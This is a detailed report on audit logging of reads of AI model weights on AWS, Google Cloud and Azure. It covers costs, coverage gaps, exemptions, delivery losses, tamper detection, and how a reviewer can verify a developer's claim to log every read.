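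Arvados' *Bug #21901* reports that the open-source data platform's server logged each 8 MiB segment of a large download separately, which caused excessive load and misleading statistics. It proposes logging only the first segment. That would greatly reduce the log volume, but a reviewer could no longer tell whether a download had finished.

A developer can get most of the saving without losing any entries by requesting larger pieces:

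| Size of each request | Requests per load | Logging charge per load | 10,000 loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 1,000,000 | $1.00 | $10,000 |
| 8 MB | 125,000 | $0.125 | $1,250 |
| 256 MiB | About 3,700 | $0.004 | $37 |
| A whole 17 GB shard | About 59 | Far below one cent | Under $1 |

The loader that AWS tested could use pieces of 256 MiB, so the $1,250 figure is on the high side for a developer that has tuned its loading. A thief can also choose the piece size, but this barely changes the bill.

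Logging the reads can still cost more than the reads themselves. Toor, of the rival storage company Cloudian, lists the price of S3 read requests as $0.0004 per 1,000, which comes to 5 cents for the 125,000 requests in one load. Logging them costs two and a half times as much, or about 13 cents. That is small next to the cost of the servers, though it may look high on the storage bill alone. A machine with eight data-centre GPUs rents for tens of dollars an hour, so 13 cents buys well under a minute of its time.

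### Keeping and searching the entries

The $1,250 covers delivery to a bucket. The developer also pays to store the log, and that cost depends on the size of each entry. At roughly 2 KB per entry, 1.25 billion entries come to 2.5 TB. CloudTrail compresses its files, typically to between a tenth and a fifth of their original size according to AWS, so a month's log would occupy 250 to 500 GB.

Enterprise Storage Forum lists standard S3 storage in AWS's eastern US regions at $0.023 per GB a month, so storing one month's log costs $6 to $12 a month. If the developer kept seven years of such logs at that price, it would eventually pay roughly $500 to $1,000 a month. It could pay less by moving old files to archive storage, as AWS suggests, but would then have to restore them before searching, which is awkward during an investigation.

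Searching the logs is also cheap. Athena, AWS's service for querying files in S3, costs $5 per terabyte scanned, so one search through the whole month's log would cost $12.50 even if the log were uncompressed.

Customers can also send the events to CloudWatch, which in AWS's worked example costs $0.25 per GB for delivery and $0.50 per GB for ingestion, or about $1,750 for the same month's events. Existing CloudTrail Lake customers pay the same total of $0.75 per GB under its one-year plan, which includes the first year of storage.

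S3's server access log is a much cheaper way to record reads. AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* lists no cost for it beyond storage. But AWS delivers these records on a best-effort basis, and its *Logging requests with server access logging* warns that the log is not meant to be a complete accounting of requests. A developer that uses this log alone to save $1,250 a month therefore can't claim to log every read. It could instead run both logs and check one against the other, since the server access log adds little to the bill.

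### The same loads on Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud charges $0.50 per GiB of log data, after a free 50 GiB per project each month. The price includes 30 days of storage and all searches. With 2 KB entries and one entry per request, 10,000 loads produce about 2,330 GiB and cost about $1,140, close to the AWS figure. Each month of storage beyond the first 30 days adds $0.01 per GiB, or about $23 for those entries.

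The result scales with the assumed entry size, so entries of 4 KB would roughly double it. At 2 KB per entry, the free allowance covers more than 200 complete loads a month, so a developer with an old model whose weights are rarely read could log every read without paying Google for ingestion.

A busier customer can avoid the ingestion charge by sending entries somewhere other than Google's log store. Google Cloud doesn't charge for the routing, though the destination may charge for receiving the data. Google also suggests filtering out low-value entries, or a percentage of them. A developer that kept only one in ten entries for reads of its weights would have an incomplete record, though sampling at that rate is sensible for studying performance.

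Azure also charges by log size and has three ingestion plans. Pump's *Azure Monitor Pricing*, a guide from a cloud-cost company, lists $2.30 per GB for Analytics Logs, $0.50 for Basic Logs and $0.05 for Auxiliary Logs, though Microsoft's *Azure Monitor pricing* says actual prices depend on the customer's agreement and the exchange rate. If Azure billed for all 2.5 TB, the month would cost about $5,700 with Analytics Logs, $1,250 with Basic Logs and $125 with Auxiliary Logs, provided storage logs qualify for those plans.

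The Analytics figure is probably much too high. Microsoft doesn't bill for some standard columns or the JSON wrapper, and says the billable size is often less than half the size of the full entry. The cheaper plans also offer weaker search tools and charge for each query. A developer can instead export the logs to a storage account for a separate charge per GB, but then needs its own tools to search them.

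### Logging the weights without logging everything

Logging costs more if a developer also logs reads of its training data, especially if the data is stored as many small files. If an image model trains on a billion separate files of 100 KB each, 100 TB in all, one pass through them makes a billion requests, for which CloudTrail charges $1,000. A hundred passes across various experiments cost $100,000. Packing the same images into large files and reading 8 MB at a time would cut each pass to 12.5 million requests and $12.50. Reads of a text collection already packed this way also cost little to log.

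A company with many research teams may not know how all its data is stored, so turning on read logging for every bucket could be unexpectedly expensive. AWS customers can limit the cost with event selectors, rules that specify which data events a CloudTrail trail records. The customer can clear the default of all buckets and add only those that hold weights. CloudTrail can also select by prefix, the first part of an object's name, so weights don't strictly need their own bucket.

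Giving the weights a separate bucket is still sensible. The developer can then log everything in it without having to predict what researchers will name their files, whereas a prefix rule silently omits any shard saved under another name. AWS recommends logging data events for any bucket with sensitive or business-critical data, which clearly includes a closed model's weights.

Cost is a fair reason not to log every read of a large training set, but a poor one for having no read log of the weights. Even logging a million loads a month in 8 MB pieces would cost $125,000 on AWS, and a developer running servers on that scale could cut this to about $3,700 by using 256 MiB pieces. The staff time needed to set up the logging and investigate odd entries probably costs more than the log itself. A small laboratory might struggle to spare that time, but it could at least keep the entries in case it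 needs them later.

### Reads that AWS already counts

AWS bills customers for read requests, so it has to count them whether or not the customer keeps a log. The billing total doesn't identify who read which shard, but it may include reads that a log lacks. AWS acknowledges that a customer's usage reports can contain requests missing from the server access log.

The bill can also help a reviewer check whether read logging was on. AWS charges for every data event that a trail delivers and lists the charge under the usage type DataEventsRecorded, with a code for the Region. If a month's bill has no such line for a Region, no trail delivered data events from that Region that month. Events sent only to CloudTrail Lake appear under other usage types, so the reviewer should ask about those too. A large number on the line is weaker evidence that reads were logged, because the events could be uploads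 or come from a different bucket.

GuardDuty analyses reads rather than only counting them, and it can do so without the customer's own log through a direct connection to S3, introduced in AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty expands threat detection coverage* (2020). AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty* gives example prices of $0.80 per million S3 data events for the first 500 million in a month and $0.40 per million for the next 500 million. If the lower rate also applied above a billion, all 1.25 billion events would cost $700. The actual cost could be lower, because GuardDuty filters out events classified as irrelevant to security.

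A customer could therefore pay $700 a month for the analysis and still have no list of reads to show a reviewer, because the list costs another $1,250. AWS has the information even if the customer declines the log, although delivering and storing billions of records does cost AWS something.

### The dispute over paid logs

The dispute over whether cloud providers should charge for security logs intensified in July 2023, when Microsoft disclosed that hackers based in China had broken into email accounts at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. The State Department had spotted the intrusion in log entries showing access to individual mail items. Microsoft included those entries only in its more expensive licences, so many other customers had no comparable records to check.

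Senator Ron Wyden compared charging extra for security logs to selling a car and charging extra for seatbelts and airbags. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, argued that charging for necessary logs leaves organisations unable to investigate attacks properly. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had defended the company at a congressional hearing in 2021, after an earlier wave of intrusions, by saying that it was a for-profit company and designed its products to earn a return. A better argument for charging is that logs cost money to store and customers' needs differ greatly, so a company that stores holiday photographs shouldn't have to subsidise a complete record of another customer's billion reads.

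Within days of the disclosure, Microsoft agreed to include the detailed email records and other logs in its standard licences at no extra charge, and to extend the standard retention period from 90 to 180 days. In 2024, the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, which had investigated the intrusion, recommended that cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging in their routine service at no extra charge.

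Those concessions applied to Microsoft's office and email products. Azure's storage logs are still off by default, and Microsoft has since widened its charges for exporting resource logs. According to Microsoft's documentation for Azure in China, export charges extend to all remaining resource types on 15 June 2026, except for exempt log categories. The charges apply to logs sent to a storage account, to Microsoft's event-streaming service or to a partner's product. Logs sent to Microsoft's own analysis service are still charged at the existing ingestion price.

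The critics' case is strongest for customers such as small public agencies, which may be attractive targets and have little money for security. An AI developer with a valuable model can easily afford the read log, so making it free would matter less than turning it on by default. A free log that is off by default would still miss every read before an administrator enables it.

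## Which reads an enabled log covers

A developer that turns on read logging must also choose which reads to log. On AWS, a customer can select reads by type of storage, object name, operation and caller. On Google Cloud, an administrator can exempt particular accounts from logging. On Azure, each storage account needs its own setting. A developer can therefore truthfully claim to have enabled read logging even if its log omits most reads of the weights.

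### How an AWS trail selects events

AWS's *Filtering data events by using advanced event selectors* lists the fields that a trail's event selectors can use. The table shows six of them, each with a setting that would leave reads of model weights out of the log.

| Field | What it selects by | A choice that would omit reads of weights |
|---|---|---|
| resources.type | Type of resource | Ordinary S3 objects only, when the weights are in a directory bucket |
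| resources.ARN | Full name of the object, including its bucket | A prefix that doesn't match the names of a new model's files |
| eventName | Operation | Uploads and deletions only |
| readOnly | Reads or writes | Writes only |
| userIdentity.arn | Principal | Everyone except the serving program |
| sessionCredentialFromConsole | Whether the request came from AWS's web console | Console sessions only |

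A selector for data events must specify a resource type, but the other five fields are optional filters. Without them, the trail records every read and write of that type of resource.

AWS also offers ready-made templates, including one that logs only events from the web console. A trail with this template would record an employee's download through the console but omit every load by the serving program, which doesn't use the console. Another template logs only reads. It may omit the copying of a shard from one bucket to another, because the copy creates a new object and so fits AWS's definition of a write event. A developer should therefore log both reads and writes.

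A selector can combine several conditions on one field. An event must match at least one inclusion and no exclusions. Suppose a developer wants to log reads of files in its weights bucket whose names end in ".safetensors", a common format for weights. If it enters the bucket and the ending as two inclusions, the trail will log reads of every file in that bucket, plus reads of every .safetensors file in any other bucket. That mistake only adds entries, but an overly broad exclusion removes entries, and the log itself doesn't show that they are missing.

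One of AWS's examples logs all data events in a bucket except those by a role called bucket-scanner-role. This is a sensible way to save money, since a scanner presumably opens every file and would fill the log with routine entries. With model weights, though, the role that produces the most entries can also read everything. If the developer in the earlier cost example excluded its serving role, it would save nearly all of the $1,250 a month, but the log would have no entries for 10,000 complete loads or for a theft by someone with that role's credentials. AWS's example also excludes any other role whose name starts the same way, so a reviewer should ask for a list of the roles that such a rule covers.

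Some exclusions are harmless. AWS advises customers not to log data events on the bucket that receives the trail's own files, because each delivery would create another log entry. If the developer has excluded one bucket, a reviewer should check that it holds only logs.

An account can have more than one trail, and AWS describes a set-up in which one trail records reads and another records writes. A reviewer who saw only the write trail would find no reads, so the developer should provide the selectors for every trail.

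### Types of S3 storage

AWS requires customers to add each resource type explicitly, and AWS's *AdvancedFieldSelector* allows only one type per selector. S3 has separate types for objects in ordinary buckets, objects in directory buckets, access points, and S3 storage on a customer's own premises.

Directory buckets belong to S3 Express One Zone, a version of S3 designed for fast access, so a developer might well use them for weights that servers load often. According to AWS, a trail can log their objects only if it uses advanced event selectors. The older, basic selectors can't log objects in directory buckets, even when set to cover all current and future S3 buckets.

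AWS added CloudTrail logging of object reads in directory buckets in July 2024 (*Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports logging of all events*, 2024). Before that, CloudTrail recorded the creation and deletion of these buckets but not reads of their contents. A developer that kept weights in a directory bucket before July 2024 can't have a CloudTrail record of reads from that period, whatever settings it chose.

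An access point is a named entrance to a bucket, with its own address and access rules. A developer might give its researchers one access point and its serving program another. AWS lists access points as a separate resource type, but a selector for ordinary objects may still cover reads made through them. In AWS's *Monitoring and logging access points*, the sample entry for such a read lists the object and the bucket as well as the access point. A developer can select both types to avoid relying on this, or can test it by reading one file through the access point and checking the log for an entry.

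The sample entry for an access point attached to a volume on Amazon FSx, AWS's file system service, lists only the volume, which is another resource type. A reviewer who searched the log for a bucket's name would miss that read.

A Multi-Region Access Point sends each request to the closest of several buckets. AWS's *Monitoring and logging requests made through a Multi-Region Access Point* gives an example with buckets in Oregon, Mumbai and Frankfurt. S3 might send a request from India to the Mumbai bucket, and CloudTrail would log it as a read from that bucket under the access point's address. AWS recommends a trail that includes every Region involved. A developer that logged only the Oregon bucket could miss every read of the copies in Mumbai and Frankfurt.

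### Reads by other accounts

When someone reads an object that belongs to another account, CloudTrail checks the event against the trails in both accounts. In AWS's example, Mary fetches an object from someone else's bucket. If both accounts log such events, CloudTrail delivers one copy to Mary's trail and one to the owner's, and charges each account for its copy. Bob also has permission to use the bucket and has set a trail to log all S3 buckets, but he gets no entry for Mary's read because he neither made the request nor owns the bucket.

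A developer that keeps its weights in its own account is in the owner's position, but one that works with a cloud partner may be in Bob's. If the partner keeps a copy of the weights in its own account, the developer's trail records only the developer's own requests, even if the developer adds the partner's bucket to its selectors. Any claim about every read of that copy depends on the partner's log.

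According to AWS, bucket owners receive records of object requests even if they don't own the object or have permission to read it. But if an outside account uses an email address to give someone access to an object, the bucket owner's entry shows only that the outside account changed the access control list, not who gained access. When a request is refused, CloudTrail sometimes redacts or omits the entry in the requesting account's records.

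### Failed requests on AWS

CloudTrail records anonymous requests and requests that S3 refuses because the caller lacks permission. According to AWS, it doesn't deliver records of requests that have invalid credentials or that fail because S3 redirects them. These failed requests return no weights, so leaving them out of the log doesn't make a claim about reads false. But the missing entries could have warned the developer that someone was trying to get in. The server access log records failed authentication, which is another reason to run it alongside CloudTrail.

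Neither log includes requests that a VPC endpoint's policy denies. A VPC endpoint is a private connection between a customer's virtual network and an AWS service, and its policy limits which requests may pass through. If an intruder on a serving machine tries to send a shard to an outside bucket and the policy blocks the attempt, neither log will have an entry for it, even though the developer urgently needs to know about the intruder.

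In February 2025, AWS (2025) began letting the endpoint's owner log these denials for S3 and four other services as a separate category called network activity events. A trail doesn't record these events by default, and logging them costs extra. According to AWS's *Logging network activity events*, the customer must also explicitly configure each event source. A developer that has turned on data events for every bucket could therefore still have no record of blocked attempts.

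### Inheritance and exemptions on Google Cloud

In Google Cloud, turning on DATA_READ for Cloud Storage covers all the buckets in a project, because the setting has no field for a bucket or an object name. A developer could still leave weights uncovered by keeping them in a project where nobody has turned on the log.

Google Cloud combines the settings from the organisation, its folders of projects and each project, so an organisation's DATA_READ setting also covers projects that employees create later. Exemptions combine too, so a project's administrator can exempt more principals but can't remove an exemption that the organisation has set. The organisation's setting alone therefore doesn't determine whose reads a project logs.

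The setting is part of the access policy for the project, folder or organisation. A project's policy might contain this:

```yaml
auditConfigs:
- service: storage.googleapis.com
  auditLogConfigs:
  - logType: DATA_READ
    exemptedMembers:
    - serviceAccount:model-loader@example-project.iam.gserviceaccount.com
  - logType: DATA_WRITE
```

This configuration turns on logging for reads and writes of stored objects but exempts the account called model-loader from the read log. Google Cloud doesn't log an exempted principal's operations of the exempted type. If model-loader is the account that loads weights onto servers, it could easily make 99 per cent of reads, and the log would contain only the other 1 per cent. Deleting the two lines about exempted members would add the account's future reads to the log, unless a higher level also exempts it.

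A reviewer could miss the exemption in Google Cloud's web console, because the console shows a tick when a type of logging is on and shows the number of exempted principals in a separate column. Principals can include groups, and if an exemption covers a group, the reviewer needs to know who belongs to it.

Coverage can also be better than the policy at one level suggests, because a project may inherit read logging from its organisation even though its own policy has no audit section. Google provides a command for printing the policy at each level, and a reviewer should ask for the output from every level. The reviewer also needs to see any routing rules that keep entries out of Google's log store.

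### Public objects and browser downloads

Even with DATA_READ on and no exemptions, Google's audit logs do not track access to public objects, according to Google Cloud. If an administrator makes a bucket of weights public for an hour, the Admin Activity log records the change, but the read log has no entries for downloads during that hour. Google's wording refers to the object rather than the caller, so the gap may include employees who read the same files while signed in. By contrast, an AWS trail with the right selectors includes anonymous requests.

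A developer can remove the problem by enforcing public access prevention, which stops anyone from making the objects public. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage threat model report*, updated in May 2026, recommends this for individual buckets or for a whole organisation. It also recommends enabling Data Access logs for all buckets with sensitive data.

The other limit applies when people sign in and download a file through a browser outside Google's console. Google Cloud logs the download but removes the person's email address and network address, so the developer can't tell from the entry who read the file. For both limits, Google suggests considering usage logs, a separate type of Cloud Storage log.

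### Keys, signed links and anonymous callers on Azure

On Azure, read logging covers only the storage accounts that have a diagnostic setting. According to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot with storage resource logs*, the logs also separate Blob Storage from other services in the same account, such as Table Storage and Queue Storage. A developer that keeps weights in Blob Storage therefore needs a setting on Blob Storage in each account that holds them.

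Azure records how each caller got access. The table shows what an entry contains about the caller, except the network address. A hash is a short code computed from the original text, so someone who has the original can confirm a match.

| How the caller obtained access | What the entry contains |
|---|---|
| An identity in Microsoft Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service | The ID of the user or application |
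| Account key | Which of the storage account's two keys the caller used, with a hash of it |
| Signed link | Which key signed the link, with hashes of the key and of the link's signature |
| No credentials | The label "Anonymous" |

Microsoft's *Best practices for monitoring Azure Blob Storage* acknowledges that account keys and signed links don't allow individuals to be audited. A developer that gives each recipient a different link can record who received which one and match the hash in a log entry to a recipient, though the recipient may have passed the link on. Microsoft recommends blocking both methods and using Entra identities instead. Doing so would help a reviewer far more than a longer log of reads by unidentified people.

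Microsoft lists StorageRead among the logs that support ingestion-time transformation, which lets customers filter or change entries before storing them. A diagnostic setting that includes StorageRead therefore doesn't guarantee that every entry reached the log store.

Azure also has an older type of read log, which some developers may still use. Microsoft's *Azure Storage analytics logging* says this log is not guaranteed to be complete and recommends the newer resource logs. The older log includes successful anonymous reads but omits most failed ones. It can also omit requests with an invalid signed link, which Azure treats as anonymous. Microsoft leaves these requests out because customers pay to store the logs, and an attacker could otherwise run up a customer's bill by sending huge numbers of bad requests.

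### Microsoft's exposure of 38 TB through a signed link

In June 2023, the cloud security company Wiz told Microsoft that it had found a signed link in a public code repository belonging to Microsoft's AI research division. Microsoft's researchers had published the link so that people could download open-source image recognition models. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link gave access to the entire storage account, which contained another 38 TB of private data. This data included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages. Anyone with the link could also change or delete the files.

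The first version of the link appeared in July 2020. In October 2021, somebody replaced it with a version valid until 2051. Microsoft cancelled that version on 24 June 2023, two days after Wiz's report, so some version of the link had been public for almost three years. Microsoft's scanning system had detected the link at some point but wrongly marked the finding as a false positive.

The storage account was private and would have looked private to an administrator who inspected it. A user creates this type of link on their own computer by signing it with the account key, so Azure has no record of the signing. The activity log may show that somebody fetched the key, but not what they signed with it. An administrator therefore can't get a list of existing links from Azure, and a read log shows only the links that people have used.

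If StorageRead was on for the account's Blob Storage, each log entry would have included the time, the file's path, the caller's network address, the amount of data and the hash of the link. Outsiders were supposed to use the link, so the hash alone wouldn't have distinguished a student downloading a model from an intruder. The path would have been much more useful, because nobody outside Microsoft had a legitimate reason to fetch a backup of an employee's computer. Investigators would have needed to check the hashes of both versions of the link, and they would have found network addresses rather than names. To check whether anyone had tampered with the models, they would also have needed the StorageWrite and StorageDelete logs.

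Microsoft hasn't said whether those logs were on. In its account of the incident, Microsoft (2023) confirmed that Wiz had used the link to access information in the storage account. It didn't say whether anyone else had done so, or what records its investigators examined. It concluded that customers were not at risk. A Microsoft spokesperson told the news outlet The Record that the company had confirmed that "no customer data was exposed", and that the incident put no other internal services at risk.

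Those statements are mostly about what was in the account. Microsoft could have confirmed that it held no customer data by examining the files, without knowing who had read them. Microsoft did advise its customers to turn on storage logs so that they could track how callers obtained access, but that advice isn't evidence about the logs on this account.

If the logs were off, Microsoft would still have had Azure's automatic metrics, which Wiz says Azure keeps for up to 93 days. When Microsoft cancelled the link, the metrics would have gone back to late March 2023, covering less than 9 per cent of the time since July 2020. They could show how much data left the account through signed links, but the total would combine downloads of the public models with any downloads of the private files.

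A developer that keeps an open model and a closed one in the same storage account could expose the closed model in the same way. Wiz recommends a dedicated storage account for anything a company shares with outsiders. An overly broad link would then expose only files the company had already decided to share.

### Settings for a reviewer to check

A reviewer first needs a list of every bucket and storage account that has held a copy of the weights, with the account or project that owns each one. The reviewer can then compare that list with the settings below.

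| Cloud | Settings to request | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The event selectors of every trail and CloudTrail Lake store, in each account and Region with weights | They include every type of S3 storage in use and both reads and writes, and don't exclude any files, operations or roles that matter |
| Google Cloud | The audit section of the access policy for the organisation, folders and projects; the log routing rules; public access prevention | DATA_READ and DATA_WRITE are on for Cloud Storage, the developer can justify any exemption, no rule discards the entries, and nobody can make the weights public |
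| Azure | The diagnostic settings for Blob Storage in each storage account; any ingestion-time transformations; the permitted methods of access | StorageRead, StorageWrite and StorageDelete are on, no transformation removes entries, and the account blocks keys, signed links and anonymous access or the developer can explain why not |

The reviewer should get these settings as exports from the cloud provider's tools, because a written summary could leave out an exemption. If the developer has a good reason for an exemption, such as a scanner that reads every file each night, it can keep it but should narrow its claim to "we log every read except those by the scanner."

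The developer can also run a quick test. For each bucket, it reads one small file as each role that has access, including the serving program's, and through each permitted access point or type of signed link. It then shows the reviewer the matching log entries. If one is missing, either the settings have a gap or someone has misunderstood them. Both the test and the exports apply only to the current settings, so a claim about past reads also needs the history of those settings.

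## Whether the log ran without gaps

A read log that is configured well today can still be missing earlier reads. Somebody may have turned it off temporarily, the cloud provider may have failed to deliver some entries, or somebody may have deleted or edited entries later. The default log of configuration changes is the best evidence of whether the read log stayed on.

### Changes to the log settings

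Turning a read log on or off, or reducing what it records, is a control-plane operation, so it should appear in the log that each provider keeps by default. If that default log covers the whole period under review and contains no such change, the read-log settings that the developer exports today applied throughout.

| Cloud | Entries to look for | How long the default log keeps them |
|---|---|---|
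| AWS | PutEventSelectors, StopLogging, UpdateTrail, DeleteTrail | 90 days |
| Google Cloud | SetIamPolicy on a project, folder or organisation | 400 days |
| Azure | Microsoft.Insights/diagnosticSettings/write, and the same name ending in /delete | 90 days |

On AWS, PutEventSelectors changes which events a trail records, so one call can stop the trail recording reads while it still records uploads. StopLogging halts the trail, DeleteTrail removes it, and UpdateTrail changes other settings, such as the bucket that receives the files. Changes to the settings of S3's separate server access log appear as PutBucketLogging. A reviewer should search for trail changes in the Region where the developer created the trail. If the trail covers a whole organisation, the entries should be in the organisation's management account.

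According to AWS, the event history keeps collecting account activity after a customer stops or deletes a trail. It shows the past 90 days of that activity, so stopping a trail doesn't hide the fact that someone stopped it.

The search takes longer on Google Cloud. The read-log setting is part of the access policy, so the reviewer has to open each SetIamPolicy entry to see whether it records a change to logging or just an administrator giving a colleague a role. Projects, folders and organisations also have separate logs, and a change at any of these levels can matter.

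An administrator can turn off Google's read log by accident. If someone submits a project policy with an empty auditConfigs section, Google Cloud turns off the Data Access logs set for that project, apart from some BigQuery logs. If the policy has no auditConfigs section, the existing settings don't change. A developer can guard against this by turning on the read log for the whole organisation, since a project can't override that setting.

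According to Google Cloud's *Cloud Audit Logs overview*, Google generates Admin Activity entries, which record configuration changes, even if a customer disables the logging service's API.

On Azure, changes to diagnostic settings should appear in the activity log under the names in the table. An entry can also identify who made the change. Microsoft recommends relying on the object ID, a unique code for each user or application, because an entry may not include a name or email address.

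### Logs that stop while their settings look correct

Azure can deliver logs to a storage account behind a firewall only if the firewall has an exception for trusted Microsoft services, according to Microsoft's *Diagnostic settings in Azure Monitor*. If an administrator removes that exception, deliveries will fail even though the diagnostic setting for the weights still looks correct.

Reorganising the storage can also interrupt the log. Microsoft tells customers who rename a resource, or move it to another resource group or subscription, to delete its diagnostic settings. The developer then has to create new settings, which should start sending data within 90 minutes. Even a short gap could matter, because at the fastest loading speed AWS measured, someone could read all 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 in about three minutes.

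On AWS, CloudTrail can't deliver its log files if someone breaks the access policy of the bucket that receives them. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* says that CloudTrail retries delivery for 30 days if it can't reach the bucket. Fixing the policy within that time should recover the missing files, but after two months some are probably lost for good. The reviewer should therefore look for PutBucketPolicy entries on the log bucket as well as on the buckets that hold weights.

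Changes to server access log settings take time to take effect. AWS warns that in the hour after a customer turns on logging for a bucket, S3 may log some requests and not others. A developer shouldn't treat the log for that hour as complete.

### A two-week gap in February

Suppose a reviewer asks on 1 December 2026 for a record of every read over the past year. The developer keeps its weights on AWS, and its trail now records all reads. On 10 February, an engineer who wanted to save money set the trail to record only writes. A colleague noticed and restored the setting on 24 February.

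The event history recorded both changes, but AWS dropped one entry around 11 May and the other around 25 May. On 1 December, the history goes back only to 2 September. The reviewer sees a correct setting and no record of changes to it, and could easily conclude that the log was on all year. The February bill doesn't show the gap either, because it still includes charges for data events before, during and after those two weeks.

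If a trail had delivered the management events to an archive that kept them for years, the archive would contain two PutEventSelectors entries, dated 10 and 24 February. The developer could then make the narrower but true claim that it logged reads all year except between those dates.

A separate trail is a better way to archive these events. AWS describes a set-up in which one trail delivers all management events to one bucket and another delivers all data events to a different bucket. If someone stops the data-event trail, the management-event trail still records the change. A single trail would record that it was stopped but nothing afterwards, so a later change to the bucket's access rules would appear only in the event history, and only for 90 days.

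Google's default log would be just long enough for this review, since it keeps entries for 400 days, and 400 days before 1 December 2026 is 27 October 2025. That leaves only a 35-day margin over a full year, so a reviewer of calendar year 2026 would have to collect the entries for 1 January by about 5 February 2027. On Azure, the developer would have the same problem as on AWS and would need a diagnostic setting that exports the activity log.

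The archive also needs a record of the initial log settings. An entry for a changed setting may contain only the new value, so the first entry for a setting doesn't necessarily show the previous value. A developer can export all its log settings on the day the archive begins and store them with it.

### A scheduled test read

Sometimes a gap is visible in the read log itself. If servers load a model hundreds of times a day, two weeks with no recorded reads would be an obvious gap, but would look normal for an old model that nobody uses.

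A developer can detect a gap in the log by having a small program read a test file in the weights bucket once a minute. This produces 525,600 entries a year, which AWS would log for about 53 cents. If the entries stop, either the program or the log failed, and the program's own records should show which.

This test is easy to run but covers only one path. If an administrator excluded the serving program's role from the trail, the test entries would keep arriving while thousands of real reads went unrecorded. So the developer still needs the history of the trail's settings.

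### What the providers promise about delivery

A log can have gaps even if nobody touched its settings. AWS says it delivers S3's server access logs only on a best-effort basis. Most records arrive within a few hours, but a record can arrive much later, twice or never. AWS says it rarely loses or duplicates records.

A developer can detect a large loss by comparing the number of reads in this log with the number in its usage reports.

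AWS doesn't attach the same warning to CloudTrail, and in its comparison of the two logs it recommends CloudTrail for recording actions on objects. CloudTrail delivers entries about five minutes after a request, on average. AWS doesn't guarantee that time and refers customers to its service level agreement. Such agreements usually offer a partial refund when a service falls short, but a refund doesn't recover a lost entry. CloudTrail is still a much better basis than the server access log for a claim about every read.

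Google promises to always log configuration changes. In its overview, it makes no such promise about Data Access logs and refers customers to a separate list of quotas and limits. A developer whose servers load weights in small pieces could generate billions of entries a month, so it should check those quotas and ask Google what happens to entries that exceed them.

According to Microsoft's *Resource logs in Azure Monitor*, Azure's current logs "aren't completely lossless". Azure stores each entry temporarily, forwards it, and retries if something fails, but Microsoft offers no transactional guarantee that every operation will produce an entry in the log. Microsoft says it prioritizes fixing any persistent source of loss, but that temporary faults may still cause small losses.

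These losses should be rare if the developer sends its logs to Azure's own log store. According to Microsoft, Azure checks that each record has reached the store before removing it from the delivery process. If the store is unavailable or limiting incoming data, Azure holds the records and retries for many hours.

The risk may be greater with Event Hubs, Microsoft's service for streaming data to other systems. In a troubleshooting article, Microsoft warns that there is a good chance of losing events when the receiving event hub is throttled, meaning that it refuses some requests because too many are arriving. A developer can check the hub's count of throttled requests, and can also create a second diagnostic setting that sends the same logs to a storage account. Azure allows up to five settings per resource.

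Current Azure logs are still better than the older, best-effort "classic" storage logs, but the two are easy to confuse. Tenable's *3.13 Ensure Storage logging is Enabled for Blob Service*, a deprecated checklist item from a security software company, gives two sets of instructions for turning on read logging. The steps for Azure's web portal create a current diagnostic setting, but the command-line instruction turns on the older log and sets it to keep entries for 90 days. A reviewer who hears that a developer passed this check should therefore ask which log the developer has.

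### Late entries and missing categories

An entry that looks missing may be in a later file. Azure archives resource logs in a storage account as hourly files. Microsoft's *Send Azure resource logs to Log Analytics workspaces* explains that Azure puts each entry in the file for the hour it arrived, so a read at 14:58 may be in the file for 15:00. A reviewer should search a few hours beyond the period of interest and rely on the time recorded in each entry.

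Azure creates the archive container for a log category only when the first entry in that category arrives. A developer with no container called insights-logs-storageread therefore has no archived reads, even if it says it has archived them for a year.

A log category can apparently fail to record events even when its setting is on. In *StorageDelete logs not appearing in StorageBlobLogs or insights-logs-storagedelete despite diagnostic settings enabled*, Poojary (2026) reported that Azure logged uploads but never deletions for two storage accounts. Poojary had recreated the settings several times and tested deletions through the web portal and the command line. A Microsoft moderator suggested trying another region and, if that failed, opening a support ticket, but the thread ends without an explanation.

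This is one customer's experience, and it involved deletions rather than reads. It is still a good reason to test each category with a real request, because a reviewer who looked only at Poojary's settings would have thought deletion logging worked.

### How much a few lost entries matter

Strictly speaking, the claim that every read was recorded is false if even one entry is lost. If a month of loading produces 1.25 billion entries and the provider loses one in a million, 1,250 reads are missing from the log.

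Losses like these would hardly ever hide the theft of a large model. Suppose a thief fetches 96 shards with one request each, and the provider loses one log entry in a hundred at random, which is surely far worse than the real rate. The log would probably still contain about 95 of the 96 reads, and the chance of losing all 96 is effectively zero (0.01^96). If a small model is stored in a single file, though, one lost entry could hide the whole theft.

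The calculation assumes that the losses are independent, but a fault may well affect every entry for several minutes. The log could then miss all the reads in a quick theft. A thief is very unlikely to hit such a fault by chance, so the greater danger is an intruder who can cause one, for example by breaking the log bucket's access policy or overloading an event hub. The configuration history and the times of any known outages are therefore useful.

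### CloudTrail's signed digest files

An entry that arrived safely can still disappear later. An intruder who controls the log bucket could delete the file that contains their reads, or edit it so that another role seems to have made them. CloudTrail has a feature for detecting this, which AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* describes. It works as follows:

1. CloudTrail calculates a hash of every log file it delivers.
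2. Each hour, it creates a digest file that lists the log files delivered in that hour and their hashes. The digest also includes the hash and signature of the previous digest.
3. CloudTrail signs the digest with a private key that AWS holds.
4. Anyone with the matching public key, which AWS provides, can check the signature and then recalculate the hashes.

If an intruder deletes one line from a log file, the file no longer matches its hash in the digest. If the intruder changes that hash to match, the digest's signature becomes invalid, and the intruder can't make a new one without AWS's private key. If the intruder deletes the digest instead, the next hour's digest still refers to it.

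CloudTrail also delivers a digest for an hour with no activity. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* shows an example with an empty list of log files. A reviewer can therefore tell an hour in which CloudTrail delivered no log files from an hour whose files somebody removed.

CloudTrail turns on log file integrity validation by default when a customer creates a trail in the web console, according to AWS's *Enabling log file integrity validation for CloudTrail*. On the command line, the customer has to request it with an extra option. In both cases, somebody still has to check the digests that CloudTrail produces.

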